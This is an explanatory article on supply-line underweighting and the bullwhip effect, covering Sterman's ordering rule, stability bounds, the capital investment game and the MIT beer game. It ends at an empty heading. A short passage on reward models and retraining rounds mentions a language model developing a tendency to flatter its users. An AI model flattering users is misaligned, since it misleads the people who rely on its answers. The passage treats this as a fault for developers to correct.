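# Supply-line underweighting and the bullwhip effect in systems that people manage with delays

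## How ignoring pending corrections causes overshoot

Supply-line underweighting is the error of giving too little weight to corrections that are already on the way when controlling something through a delay. A person notices a shortfall, orders a correction, sees no change because the correction has not arrived, and orders again. When the orders arrive, they add up to more than was needed. Most of the research concerns inventories, where the error is one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow larger from the shop back to the factory. Researchers in operations management and in system dynamics (the study of feedback and delay through simulation) have worked on the problem since the late 1950s.

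*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) explains the error with the example of a diner who orders a meal whenever the waiter passes and the diner is still hungry. A few minutes after the first order, the waiter passes again. No food has come, so the diner orders a second meal, and later a third. The diner stops ordering only when the first plate arrives, and by then several more meals are on the way.

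The same instruction works for hammering a nail. The carpenter hits the nail if it sticks out, looks again, and stops when it is flush. Each blow takes effect at once, so there are no pending blows to account for. If the nail moved only after a delay, the carpenter would keep hitting it before the earlier blows had taken effect, and would drive it too deep.

Sterman acknowledges that no reasonable person orders three dinners because the first hasn't arrived yet. But many people have burned a meal on an electric stove because they turned the dial down only once the pan was hot enough, and the coil kept heating it. *Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) adds the example of a hotel shower that stays cold and then turns scalding. Whether people account for corrections that haven't yet taken effect is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks.

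### The ordering rule

These terms come from inventory management. The stock is the quantity, such as goods on a shelf, that a manager tries to hold at a target. The supply line is everything the manager has ordered that has not yet reached the stock. The lead time, L, is the number of periods an order takes to reach the stock. A backlog is customer orders not yet filled. It counts as negative stock, so a shop with empty shelves that owes its customers six cases has a stock of −6.

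Sterman lists fourteen systems with the same structure, and only some of them involve goods. A company's workforce is a stock, and its vacancies and trainees are the supply line. A city's office space is a stock, and the buildings under development are the supply line. For a drinker, the stock is the alcohol in the blood and the supply line is the alcohol still in the stomach.

Sterman's 1987 paper proposes a simple rule for how people decide what to order each period:

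$$\text{orders} = \text{expected demand} + \alpha \times (\text{target} - \text{stock} - \beta \times \text{supply line})$$

with the proviso that orders never fall below zero, since a shop cannot usually send goods back.

Expected demand is the manager's forecast of what customers will take. Ordering exactly that much replaces what leaves and keeps the stock at its current level. The term in brackets is the perceived gap, which is how far the manager believes the system falls short. The adjustment fraction, α, is the share of that gap the manager tries to close each period. A manager with α = 1 orders the whole gap at once, while one with α = 0.1 orders a tenth of the current gap each period.

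The supply-line weight, β, is the share of the supply line that the manager takes into account when ordering. A manager with β = 1 counts every pending order in full, while one with β = 0 ignores orders until they arrive, as in the diner example. Supply-line underweighting means ordering with β below 1.

A shop that sells 1,000 units a week and waits six weeks for delivery needs 6,000 units on order to keep its stock steady. A manager who counts the supply line must therefore aim for a total that includes units on order as well as stock on the shelf. In Sterman's rule, this target is the desired stock plus β times the desired supply line, where β is the fraction of the supply line the manager takes into account. If the manager ignores the supply line (β = 0), the target is just the desired stock.

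Setting α and β both to 1 gives the order-up-to rule, the standard policy of inventory theory. The manager orders expected demand plus the entire gap between a fixed target and the sum of stock and supply line, which returns the sum to the target once customers have taken that week's demand. Sterman used simulation to search for the values that kept costs lowest in his inventory experiment and arrived at this pair. This pair works because a manager who counts every pending order can correct the whole gap at once without ordering any part of it twice. Sterman credits the idea of giving goods on order the same weight as goods on hand to work by Clark and Scarf from 1960.

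The rule describes how people behave, and they don't have to compute it. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning anchoring and adjustment: people start from a readily available number, here the demand they expect, and adjust it for whatever else they notice. They mostly notice the stock, because it is in plain view and holding and shortage costs depend directly on it. The supply line is out of sight and costs nothing yet. This is a reason to expect β below 1, and β averaged 0.34 among the players in Sterman's experiment.

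Control theorists developed a production-control system that uses nearly the same formula as Sterman's rule. In *Further insights into "The stability of supply chains"*, Warburton, Disney and colleagues (2004) describe the two as identical and report that one company used the system to manage more than 6,000 products. The mathematics below therefore applies to software as well as to people.

### Twelve units short

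Suppose a shop sells exactly 20 units a week and wants 12 on the shelf, but the shelf is empty. The lead time is four weeks, so an order placed in week 1 enters the stock in week 5. Each week the manager orders half of the perceived gap (α = 0.5), and can order fewer than 20 units when there is a surplus.

With β = 0, the manager ignores units already on order. In week 1 the manager sees that the shelf is 12 units short and orders 26, the usual 20 plus 6 extra. In week 2 the shelf is still 12 short, because 20 units came in and 20 went out, so the manager orders another 6 extra. The same thing happens in weeks 3 and 4, by which time the manager has ordered 24 extra units to cover a shortage of 12.

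With β = 1, the manager also counts the supply line. Three ordinary orders, totaling 60 units, are normally on their way when the manager decides, so the target is 12 + 60 = 72. In week 1 the stock is 0 and the supply line is 60, so the perceived gap is 12 and the manager again orders 26, which is 6 extra. In week 2 the stock is still 0, but the supply line has grown to 66. The perceived gap has halved to 6, so the manager orders 3 extra, followed by 1.5 and 0.75 in the next two weeks. The total of these extra orders approaches 12 but never exceeds it.

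| Week | Extra order, β = 0 | Stock relative to desired level, β = 0 | Extra order, β = 1 | Stock relative to desired level, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | −12 | +6 | −12 |
| 2 | +6 | −12 | +3 | −12 |
| 3 | +6 | −12 | +1.5 | −12 |
| 4 | +6 | −12 | +0.8 | −12 |
| 5 | +3 | −6 | +0.4 | −6 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | −3 |
| 7 | −3 | +6 | +0.1 | −1.5 |
| 8 | −6 | +12 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 9 | −7.5 | +15 | 0 | −0.4 |
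| 10 | −7.5 | +15 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 11 | −6 | +12 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 12 | −3 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | +0.8 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | +4.5 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | +7.5 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | +9 | −18 | 0 | 0 |

In week 6, the manager who ignores the supply line sees the desired 12 units on the shelf and places the normal order of 20. But 15 surplus units are already on the way, and by week 9 the shelf holds 27. The manager cuts orders, sees no effect for four weeks, and keeps cutting. By week 16, stock is 18 units below the desired level, which means an empty shelf and a backlog of 6, a worse position than the one that started the trouble. The next surplus is about 21 units and the shortage after that about 25, even though customers buy 20 units every week.

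Both managers have the same shelf and order half the gap at a time. The shelf stays empty until week 5 in both cases, because goods take four weeks to arrive and neither manager can speed them up.

Partly accounting for pending orders reduces the overshoot but does not eliminate it. With β at 0.34, the extra orders in the first four weeks are 6, 5, 4.1 and 3.4, about 18.5 in all. The stock rises to 7.4 above the desired level, then falls to 4.1 below it, and the swings fade. A manager who saw this pattern might easily conclude that demand had been volatile.

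### When the swings die out and when they grow

The example used one value of α and one lead time. A short derivation covers all other values of both, for a single stage with steady demand and no lower limit on orders.

Write $e_t$ for the extra order in week t, the amount above or below normal demand. From one week to the next, the shortfall in the stock shrinks by whatever extra units arrive, and the supply line gains the newest order and loses the one that has just come in. Putting both changes into the ordering rule gives

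$$e_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\beta)\,e_t - \alpha(1-\beta)\,e_{t-L+1}$$

The delay enters through the last term, which represents the effect of an earlier order on the current decision. Its size depends on 1 − β, the share of the supply line that the manager ignores.

At β = 1 the last term disappears, and each extra order is 1 − α times the one before. The extra orders shrink toward zero for any α between 0 and 2. L no longer appears in the equation, so a manager who counts everything pending can use the same α whether the lead time is four weeks or forty. The stock does not overshoot when α is 1 or less. When α is between 1 and 2, the manager orders more than the whole gap, and the stock alternates above and below the target, getting closer each time.

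At β = 0 the equation becomes $e_{t+1} = e_t - \alpha\,e_{t-L+1}$, and the lead time matters a great deal. The swings die out only if

$$0 < \alpha < 2\sin\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2L-1)}\right)$$

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, credits this bound to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and proves a more general version for two linked quantities. (Matsunaga writes it as 2 cos(kπ/(2k+1)); setting k = L − 1 turns the cosine into the sine above.)

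The bound comes from the borderline case, in which a wave of orders neither grows nor fades. If the wave advances by an angle ω each week, the difference between one week's order and the next is a wave 2 sin(ω/2) times as high. The equation also sets that difference equal to α times an earlier order, so α must equal 2 sin(ω/2). The earlier order must also be at the right point in its cycle, and the slowest wave that meets this condition has ω = π/(2L − 1). Substituting this value gives the bound. Matsunaga shows that every disturbance fades when α is below the bound, and that raising α past it makes the system unstable.

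By the same derivation, a cycle at the border lasts 4L − 2 weeks, or 14 weeks when L = 4. In the example, α is slightly above the border, and the surpluses peak in weeks 9 to 10 and again in week 23. The cycle lasts more than three lead times, which may be part of why people don't recognise that their own orders caused it.

To avoid any overshoot at all, a manager with β = 0 must meet a stricter limit, $\alpha \le (L-1)^{L-1}/L^L$. The gap can close smoothly, shrinking to a fixed fraction r of its size each week, only if $r^{L-1}(1-r) = \alpha$, and the left-hand side never exceeds that limit.

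| Lead time L (weeks) | Largest α without overshoot, β = 0 | α at which swings stop fading, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.105 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.285 |
| 8 | 0.049 | 0.209 |

For a manager with β = 1, the two limits are 1 and 2 in every row. With a lead time of one week, nothing is pending when the manager decides, as with the hammer and the nail, so β makes no difference.

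The swings in the 12-unit example grew because the manager's α of 0.5 was above the table's limit of 0.445 for L = 4. With a supplier one week faster, the same habits would have produced swings that faded. So someone can manage a system acceptably for years while ignoring the supply line, then lose control when deliveries slow by a week.

A manager who ignores the supply line can still avoid overshoot by making smaller corrections, but the shelf then takes longer to refill. At α = 0.105 this manager never overshoots, but the shelf is still 5.8 units short in week 9. A manager who counts pending orders and uses α = 0.5 is 0.4 units short in the same week.

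A manager can keep the system stable without counting the whole supply line. In the equation above, the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to less than 1 whenever β exceeds one half and α is below 2, and any loop with that property settles down whatever the lead time. Warburton and colleagues found the same threshold in a continuous-time version of the model, where the longest delay the system can tolerate goes to infinity as β rises towards one half. *Behavioral causes of the bullwhip effect* (2017) likewise derives a stable region that does not depend on lead time for managers who weigh stock and pipeline separately. A manager who counts 60 percent of the supply line may still overshoot, but the swings will die out.

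For β = 0, the continuous version is stable only if the product of α and the delay stays below π/2, about 1.57. Doubling the delay therefore halves the limit on how fast the manager can react.

Sterman states that a system like this can oscillate only if the people running it at least partly ignore the delay. This is mathematically true when α is at most 1, as his model assumes.

### What the linear case leaves out

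The model's most obvious omission is that orders cannot fall below zero, so a manager with a large surplus can only stop ordering and wait. Wang, Disney and Wang (2012) added this limit in *Stability analysis of constrained inventory systems with transportation delay* and found that the system settles under exactly the same combinations of weights with or without it.

A floor changes what happens outside the boundary. In the linear model, the swings there grow forever, which is impossible in a real shop. With a floor, many swings grow to a certain size and then continue indefinitely. Some repeat in a regular cycle, while others are chaotic, meaning that they never repeat and that a tiny difference at the start leads to a quite different path. One of their simulated managers ignores the supply line and orders 80 percent of the gap. In the notation used here, the system settles when the lead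 time is L = 2 but oscillates indefinitely when it is L = 3. This agrees with the table, where the limit falls from 1 to 0.618.

The 12-unit shop behaves the same way if its customers buy only 4 units a week. The manager can then cut orders by at most 4. The opening surplus is still 15, but the stock then settles into swings from about 12 above the desired level to about 10 below, which neither grow nor die out.

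In practice, the lead time L also varies. A supplier who has run out of stock takes longer to deliver, and the buyer usually learns this late. Wang and colleagues studied managers who estimate their supply line by adding up recent orders over the lead time they believe in. If that belief is off by a single week in either direction, even the order-up-to rule oscillates instead of settling. They describe a company that paid bonuses for shorter supplier lead times. Employees earned the bonuses by changing the lead times in the planning software, which also scheduled production, while actual deliveries stayed the same. Production and inventory both swung extremely, and Wang and colleagues believe the false lead times explain at least part of this. This is one anecdote with no comparison group, but it shows how someone can intend to count the whole supply line and still get it wrong.

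Warburton and colleagues note that the method a manager uses to forecast demand does not affect whether the loop is stable, because the forecast influences orders but does not depend on the stock. A better forecast can reduce the initial disturbance, but it cannot make the loop stable if the manager's α and β lie in the unstable region.

### From one shelf to a chain

The example so far has only one shop, but that shop's orders are its supplier's demand. In the first 16 weeks, customers bought 20 units every week, while the manager with β = 0 ordered between 12.5 and 29. A wholesaler supplying the shop would see volatile demand, react to it with a delay of its own, and pass a further disturbance to the factory.

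This is the bullwhip effect, the growth in the variability of orders from each stage of a supply chain to the stage that supplies it. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), which presents open-source software for simulating such chains, gives the standard measure as a ratio of variances:

$$\text{bullwhip ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the orders a stage places}}{\text{variance of the demand it receives}}$$

If the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 1, a stage passes variation on unchanged. A higher ratio means the stage amplifies variation, and a lower one means it smooths it. If weekly demand has a standard deviation of 10 cases and the shop's orders have one of 20, the ratio is 4, since variance is the square of the standard deviation. The ratios multiply along the chain because one stage's orders are the next stage's demand. If three stages each double the variance, the factory receives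 orders with eight times the variance of customer demand.

The ratio is undefined in the 12-unit example because demand never varies, which makes the denominator zero. It also treats all variation alike, although a supplier can plan far more easily for a swing that comes every December than for an unexpected one. Some researchers therefore divide the error in forecasting a stage's orders by the error in forecasting its demand. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) reports earlier work in which common ordering policies ranked quite differently under the two measures, and some counted as amplifying under only one of them. According to *Deepbullwhip*, the forecast-error measure also tracks inventory costs more closely. Claims that one chain has "more bullwhip" than another depend partly on which measure is used.

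Some features of a supply chain, called operational causes, lead even a rational manager to amplify changes in demand, so a bullwhip ratio above 1 doesn't prove that anyone has ignored a supply line.

The idea that a company might cause its own instability goes back to Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer who founded system dynamics. *The Beer Game*, by Martinez-Moyano, Rahn and Spencer, traces the idea through interviews and MIT's archives. In 1956 and 1957 Forrester talked with people at General Electric who could not understand the swings at their household-appliance factory in Kentucky. One year it ran three shifts, seven days a week, and two or three years later half the workers had lost their jobs. The company blamed the business cycle, an explanation Forrester later called "not entirely persuasive".

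Forrester drew columns in a notebook for employees, production rate, backlog and inventory, with one line for each week. He applied the managers' own decision rules to each week's figures to calculate the next week's production. Even with constant market demand, the numbers swung as the factory's had. In 1957 Malcolm Jones, a bachelor's student whom Forrester supervised, modelled a chain of retailer, wholesaler and factory with a production lead time of 12 weeks. Forrester's 1958 article in the *Harvard Business Review* traced the effects of a sudden 10 percent rise in retail sales through a three-stage chain. The resulting oscillations grew larger and came later at each step back from the customer. The book *Industrial Dynamics* appeared in 1961, and the notebook exercise eventually became a classroom game.

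Economists had noticed the amplification well before Forrester; Sterman cites work from 1923. Forrester then located a cause inside the company. In his 1961 book, he describes disturbances "which are often blamed on conditions outside the company", and the 12-unit shop is a small example of such a disturbance.

### Reward models and retraining rounds

Corrections are also delayed in AI training. Developers often want a language model to give answers that people judge to be good, but people cannot judge every answer produced in training. So developers train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use its scores to train the language model, which is called the policy. When the policy develops a fault, such as flattering its users, developers can collect new judgements, retrain the reward model on them, and use its scores to retrain the policy. One such cycle is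 a retraining round. The policy's behaviour is the stock, and the supply line is every correction that developers have already made to the data or the reward model but that users cannot yet see.

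## One person, full information: the capital investment game

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes an experiment in which one person orders capital, meaning plant and machinery, for a simulated economy. There are no other players and no time limit, and the screen shows the value of every variable in the model. When orders swing in a real company, a manager can usually blame somebody else, such as a supplier who delivered late or a colleague who withheld figures, but a player in this experiment can't.

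### How the game works

The player manages the sector that produces capital. The goods sector, which serves consumers, orders capital from it every period. The capital sector also orders from itself, because it needs machines to make machines and they wear out. Each period, which represents two years, the player decides only how much capital to order for the capital sector's own use.

The game starts in balance. The goods sector orders 450 units each period. The capital sector has 500 units, enough to produce 500 a period, and loses 10 percent of them to wear each period, so the player needs 50 new units to replace them. Desired production, the total of all unfilled orders, is therefore 500, which equals capacity. The score is the average gap between desired production and capacity over 36 periods, or 72 simulated years. Shortages and surpluses count equally, and a lower score is better.

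In the third period the goods sector raises its orders from 450 to 500 without warning, and they stay at 500 until the end. Nothing else outside the player's control changes. At the new equilibrium, the player's sector needs about 556 units of capacity, 500 to fill the goods sector's orders and 56 to replace its own worn-out capacity.

Getting there is awkward because the player's own orders add to the demand that the sector must meet, an effect economists call the multiplier. When capacity falls short, each customer receives only part of its order and waits for the rest. The delivery delay is one period when capacity is sufficient and two when it covers only half of demand.

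Suppose no old orders are waiting, the goods sector orders 500 units, and the player orders 150. Desired production is 650 but capacity is 500, so each customer gets about 77 percent of its order. The player receives 115 units, loses 50 to wear, and now owns 565, which is already more than the long-run need. But 150 units of unfilled orders carry over. With the next 500 from the goods sector and 57 for replacement, desired production reaches about 707. The gap between desired production and capacity is now about 141 units, nearly three times the 50 that the rise in demand created, so a player who orders based on the gap will order again.

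The best response is to order heavily at once, then stop while the shortage still looks alarming. Orders peak at 260 units. Capacity peaks at 630, somewhat above its final level, so that the sector can work off its backlog. The economy returns to balance five periods after the shock, and the score is 19.

### What the players did

Sterman recruited 49 people, including MIT management and engineering students, professional economists and several company presidents. Many of the students had studied economics or control theory at length. Players received a briefing that covered the multiplier before the game began, and they could view a graph of their whole history before any decision.

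| | All 49 players (mean) | Without one extreme player | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 591 | 432 | 19 |
| First peak in capacity (units) | 2,232 | 1,703 | 630 |
| Second peak in capacity (units) | 1,139 | 1,139 | none |
| Largest order in one period (units) | 629 | 618 | 260 |
| Lowest share of demand met | 48% | 49% | 62% |
| Length of cycle (years) | 46 | 45 | no cycle |

The mean score was 31 times the optimum. One player's score of 8,229 raised the mean considerably, but the other 48 players still averaged about 23 times the optimum. The best score was 78, more than four times the optimum. Only four of the 49 players got the economy back into balance before the game ended.

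Sterman describes one trial as typical. The player ordered 150 units in year 4 and ordered more as desired production climbed, up to 500 units in year 10. Desired production peaked at 1,590 in year 12. Capacity overtook desired production between years 14 and 16, the backlog emptied, and demand collapsed. The player had been cutting orders sharply since year 10, but earlier orders kept arriving and pushed capacity past 1,600 units, more than three times its starting level. Orders then fell to zero, and capacity took 24 years to depreciate. It fell too far, and a second cycle of about the same size began.

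The second cycle is more surprising, because by then players could see that the goods sector ordered 500 units every period. In another trial, it began after the player had ordered nothing for decades to run down a surplus. By year 58, capacity had fallen to 570 and was about to lose 60 units, so the player sensibly ordered 60. That order raised total demand from 500 to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, and the shortage returned. During the surplus, the player had been trying to match capacity to current demand, which was low only because the player was ordering nothing.

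### The rule that fits their orders

Sterman fitted each player's decisions with a version of the ordering rule from the previous section. Here the starting point is the capital that wears out ("discards") instead of expected demand:

$$\text{orders} = \text{discards} + \alpha\,(\text{desired capital} - \text{capital}) + \alpha\beta\,(\text{desired supply line} - \text{supply line})$$

As before, orders cannot fall below zero. Desired capital is the amount that would meet current desired production. The desired supply line is discards multiplied by the current delivery delay, so it grows when deliveries slow. Sterman estimated the product αβ as a single number, the supply-line coefficient.

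The rule explains 85 percent of the variance in the players' pooled orders, and between 33 and more than 99 percent for individual players. It predicts individual scores less well. When Sterman simulated the game using the fitted rules, the simulated scores explained only 21 percent of the variation in the players' actual scores. The multiplier probably contributes to this, since it can turn a small error in one order into a large difference later.

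The adjustment fraction α averaged 0.55 and the supply-line coefficient 0.40, which gives a fairly good β of about 0.73. But the supply-line coefficient varied widely, from 0 to 4.44, and in 27 of the 49 trials it was either zero or not significantly different from zero. Sterman's conclusion that most players failed to take the supply line into account at all is a little too strong, because an estimate from 36 decisions can easily be too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The scores are better evidence that the weight on the supply line mattered. Players who reacted more strongly to the gap and less strongly to the supply line did significantly worse, and the two coefficients together explain 43 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the scores.

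Besides ignoring pending orders, the players failed to account for how their own orders raised demand and slowed deliveries, which Sterman counts as a separate mistake. When he simulated the rule with the average coefficients, he got cycles much like the players'. With the multiplier switched off, so that the player's orders no longer affected demand or the delivery delay, the same coefficients brought the economy back to balance quickly and without oscillation. This agrees with the linear model, where swings die out once β exceeds one half. An average player could therefore have run a small firm well with these habits. The capital game doesn't isolate the effect of supply-line underweighting, although the players who underweighted most had the most trouble. For about a fifth of them, the fitted rule produces chaos when simulated.

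The game does exclude explanations that rely on other people or on missing information. In the four-person beer distribution game, a player might order too much for fear that the others will behave foolishly. Here, one player runs the whole capital sector and has no other players to worry about. The only unknown was the goods sector's future orders, which rose once and then stayed constant.

A player can end up in balance without finding the optimum, which is arguably an unfair standard because, as Sterman agrees, it is too hard for anyone to compute while playing. The player only needs to work out that capacity should settle near 556 and to order about 56 units a period once it is there, but forty-five people did not manage this in 72 simulated years.

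### Varying the delay and the side effects

The capital game combines a delay with a strong side effect, so one experiment isn't enough to measure how much harm each does. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, set out to vary them separately. The player runs a factory for 30 steps and adjusts production to try to hold inventory at a set point. Costs rise with the square of the error, and changes in production cost twice as much as deviations in inventory.

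Part of the factory's sales changes at random by up to 20 units a period. The rest depends on the player's production, and the strength of that link ranges from −0.6 to +0.6. At +0.6, raising production by 10 units also raises sales by 6, so inventory gains 4 units a period instead of 10. Sales respond immediately, after two periods, or after four. This makes 13 combinations, and Diehl told the players before each trial which one they faced.

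Thirteen MIT students started, and nine finished all 13 trials in four sessions. The pay was a $20 base plus a performance bonus. The table gives the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, adjusted for practice, so 1 would be perfect play.

| Strength of side effect | No delay | 2 periods | 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.558 | 0.450 | 0.438 |
| −0.3 | 0.571 | 0.666 | 0.546 |
| 0 | 0.703 | – | – |
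| +0.3 | 0.640 | 0.566 | 0.662 |
| +0.6 | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.493 |

These players did far better than Sterman's. In 48 of the 117 trials they came within 50 percent of the lowest possible cost, though in four trials they spent more than 100 times as much. They did best with no side effect and worse as the effect grew stronger in either direction. This decline is significant at the 95 percent level for negative effects, but only at the 90 percent level for positive ones.

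The length of the delay made no measurable difference. Averaged over the four strengths, the figures are 0.551 without a delay, 0.553 with two periods and 0.535 with four. This doesn't refute the argument that delay causes the trouble, because Diehl delayed only the side effect. A change in production reached the inventory at once, so the players had no outstanding orders, unlike a shop that waits four weeks for its goods. Nine players are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

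Later surveys count Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995) among the experiments in which delay hurt performance. *Testing Dynamic Decision Making Under Real-Time Pressure* reports a newer one-person game in which the player controls a simulated scuba diver in real time. Delays in the effect of an action, delays in the information about it, and the speed of the game all had significant effects.

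The wider literature suggests that the task affects performance more reliably than the type of person doing it. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviews 33 empirical studies published between 1978 and 1997. Features of task complexity mostly had significant effects on performance, while no single measure of a person's cognitive or learning style explained the results.

### Does practice help?

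These results might show only that people do badly at a strange task the first time they see it. The capital game is too short to test this, because its 72 years cover only about one and a half cycles of 46 years each. The second peak in capacity was lower on average than the first, but players may have learned something or the oscillation may simply have been dying down.

Diehl's players had 13 trials each and improved their scores significantly, but it's less clear that practice helps with understanding. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, players also improved on average as they repeated the task, yet complex feedback hurt their performance as much after practice as before. The experiment includes estimates of how much weight players gave to each piece of information, and the changes in those weights from trial to trial explain how players could improve while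 gaining little insight into the system.

Smaller corrections alone could produce that pattern, since they reduce overshoot whether or not the player counts the supply line. A player who learns from experience to make smaller corrections will score better without understanding the delay any better.

Players may also know that the task is complicated. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), one group did an inventory task with the results shown in graphs, and another did it with the results shown in tables. The reasons players recorded for their decisions show that both groups knew about the complications but could not handle them effectively.

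*Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* reports that in earlier studies, seeing outcomes did not improve people's performance in dynamic tasks. In the paper's own experiment, which used simulated software projects, people performed best when they received cognitive feedback, which is information about how the quantities in a task relate to each other. But Bois, who tested a decision aid on a computer version of the capital investment game called STRATEGEM-2, writes in *Decision Support Within Complex Systems* that earlier attempts to reduce these errors had mixed results.

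Sterman accepts that people can learn to allow for a delay, and gives drinking as an example. Inexperienced drinkers keep drinking because they don't yet feel the last few glasses. Most eventually learn to count those glasses, because they feel the effects that evening and the next morning. Managers who order a factory have less chance to learn, because they may have moved to another job before it opens. In many industries the supply line is also spread among competitors, so no firm can see how much capacity is on the way.

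Delay also makes learning harder. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* reports an experiment in which slow feedback could lead people to settle on poor strategies. It adds that people who start with similar beliefs may end up with similar strategies. If so, a manager who copies experienced colleagues could pick up the same mistake. Sterman, Rahmandad and Repenning (2009), in *Effects of feedback delay on learning*, simulated learners who had to find the best way to divide resources when results came late. Learning slowed, and learners who misjudged the length of the delay often failed to find the best allocation because they credited results to the wrong decisions.

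## The beer distribution game at MIT

In the capital investment game, a single player had full information and no teammates to blame. The beer distribution game divides a similar problem among four people who sit side by side but may not talk. It grew out of Forrester's notebook exercise for General Electric, and Martinez-Moyano and colleagues trace its present name to a 1973 MIT memo. Thousands of people had played it by the time Sterman used it to measure how much weight players give to orders that haven't arrived.

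Sterman published the experiment in *Management Science* in 1989. The detailed figures below come from his 1987 working paper. Its main results, including the number of players, the average β and the size of the losses, match the 1989 results that he repeats in the 2015 chapter.

### How to run the game

Each team represents a brewery with four positions: retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Customers buy from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. The factory brews its own beer and has unlimited capacity. Pennies stand for cases of beer, players write orders on paper slips, and a face-down deck of cards shows customer demand as the cards are turned over.

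Each shipment spends a week in each of two boxes on the board, and the order slips also take time to travel. Beer therefore reaches a player's stock four weeks after the player orders it (L = 4), or later if the supplier doesn't have enough. The factory's lead time is always three weeks.

The game starts in balance. Every player has 12 cases in stock, every shipping box holds 4 cases, and every order slip reads 4. Each week, all the players go through the same steps:

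1. Add the cases in the nearest shipping box to the stock, and move the cases behind them one box closer.
2. Read the incoming order and ship that amount plus any backlog, as far as the stock allows.
3. Write down the remaining stock or backlog.
4. Move the order slips one step towards the supplier.
5. Decide how much to order, and place the new slip face down.

A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and a case of backlog costs $1.00, so the opening stock costs each player $6 a week. Each team tries to minimize the total cost of its four positions. Each player puts $1 into a kitty, and the team with the lowest total wins all of it.

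Everyone orders 4 cases a week at first, to learn the mechanics. After that, players may order any amount from zero up. In week 5, customer demand rises from 4 cases to 8 and stays there until the end. The leader doesn't announce the change, and only the retailer sees the cards. The leader tells players that the game will last 50 weeks but stops it after about 36, so that nobody plans for the finish.

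The players may not talk to each other, but they can look along the board to see how much beer the others have, and Sterman notes that their outbursts also give information away.

The game omits several reasons real firms order erratically. Prices never change and there are no bulk discounts, so nobody gains by buying early or in large batches. Each supplier has a single customer, so nobody needs to exaggerate an order to get a bigger share of scarce goods. Machines never break down. Each player is still uncertain about demand and about what the other three players will do.

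### Eleven games out of 48

Sterman collected records from 48 games with 192 players over four years. The players were undergraduate, MBA and doctoral students at MIT's Sloan School of Management, executives on short courses, and senior executives of a large computer firm. They kept their records by hand and made mistakes, so Sterman checked each game against a computer model. He discarded any game in which a position's records were off by more than a few cases a week for more than a few weeks. That left 11 games and 44 players.

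Discarding three quarters of the data probably biased the sample towards people who understood the task and played well, because the games with the largest swings and highest costs were slightly more prone to bookkeeping errors. Costs were therefore probably higher in the full set than in the 11 remaining games, though Sterman calls the effect modest. Careful record-keepers may also have been better than average at remembering their pending orders, in which case the average β among all 192 players would have been even lower.

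The 44 players are also not independent observations, because a distributor's panicked orders make the game harder for the factory and the wholesaler. For team results such as total cost, the sample is therefore 11 teams.

### What happened

| Average of 11 games | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
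| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Largest backlog (cases) | – | 25 | 46 | 45 | 23 |
| Largest stock (cases) | – | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Cost | – | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
| Benchmark cost | – | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

The games followed much the same course. The retailer's stock fell first, followed by the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more as their stocks fell and their backlogs grew, and backlogs peaked between weeks 20 and 25. When the beer arrived, stocks quickly rose past their starting level and peaked between weeks 25 and 30, while orders collapsed. A full cycle lasted about 21 weeks on average, although customer demand had changed only once.

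The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's orders and 45 times that of customer demand. The largest single increase was at the retailer, whose orders had about eight times the variance of customer demand. That ratio is high partly because customer demand hardly varied, but it shows that the amplification began with the only player who saw the true demand.

The factory had the most volatile incoming orders of the four positions, but its stock varied over a smaller range than the distributor's (73 cases versus 94). Sterman attributes this to the factory's shorter and more reliable lead time.

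Even sensible managers would have caused some amplification. When demand rises and deliveries lag, stock falls, and a manager can rebuild it only by ordering more than customers are buying. In the 2015 chapter, Sterman simulates a manufacturer that fully counts its unfinished goods. A 20 percent rise in customer orders pushes the firm's production starts 42 percent above their old level, and they then settle without oscillating. The oscillation in the game is therefore better evidence of a mistake than the amplification is.

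### Ten times the benchmark

The average team spent $2,028, while Sterman's benchmark was $204. The game is too complicated to calculate the best play, so the benchmark comes from a simulated team that uses the cheapest version of the ordering rule, which is the order-up-to rule (α = 1 and β = 1) with a constant demand forecast.

Under the rule with those settings, the retailer, wholesaler and distributor each order 4 extra cases at the start. Otherwise, every player orders exactly what the customer has just ordered. The 4 extra cases and the 12 already in stock are just enough to cover the four weeks in which a player ships 8 cases and still receives 4.

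A real player had no reason to order those extra cases, because demand had not risen yet. The benchmark therefore relies on hindsight, and "ten times the benchmark" overstates how badly people played.

A fairer comparison would be a team in which each player always orders whatever the customer has just ordered. This team never rebuilds its stock, and its retailer, wholesaler and distributor end up with permanent backlogs of 12, 8 and 4 cases. It spends about $800 over 36 weeks. The real teams spent two and a half times as much, so they would have done far better if they had ignored their inventories.

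### Fitting the ordering rule

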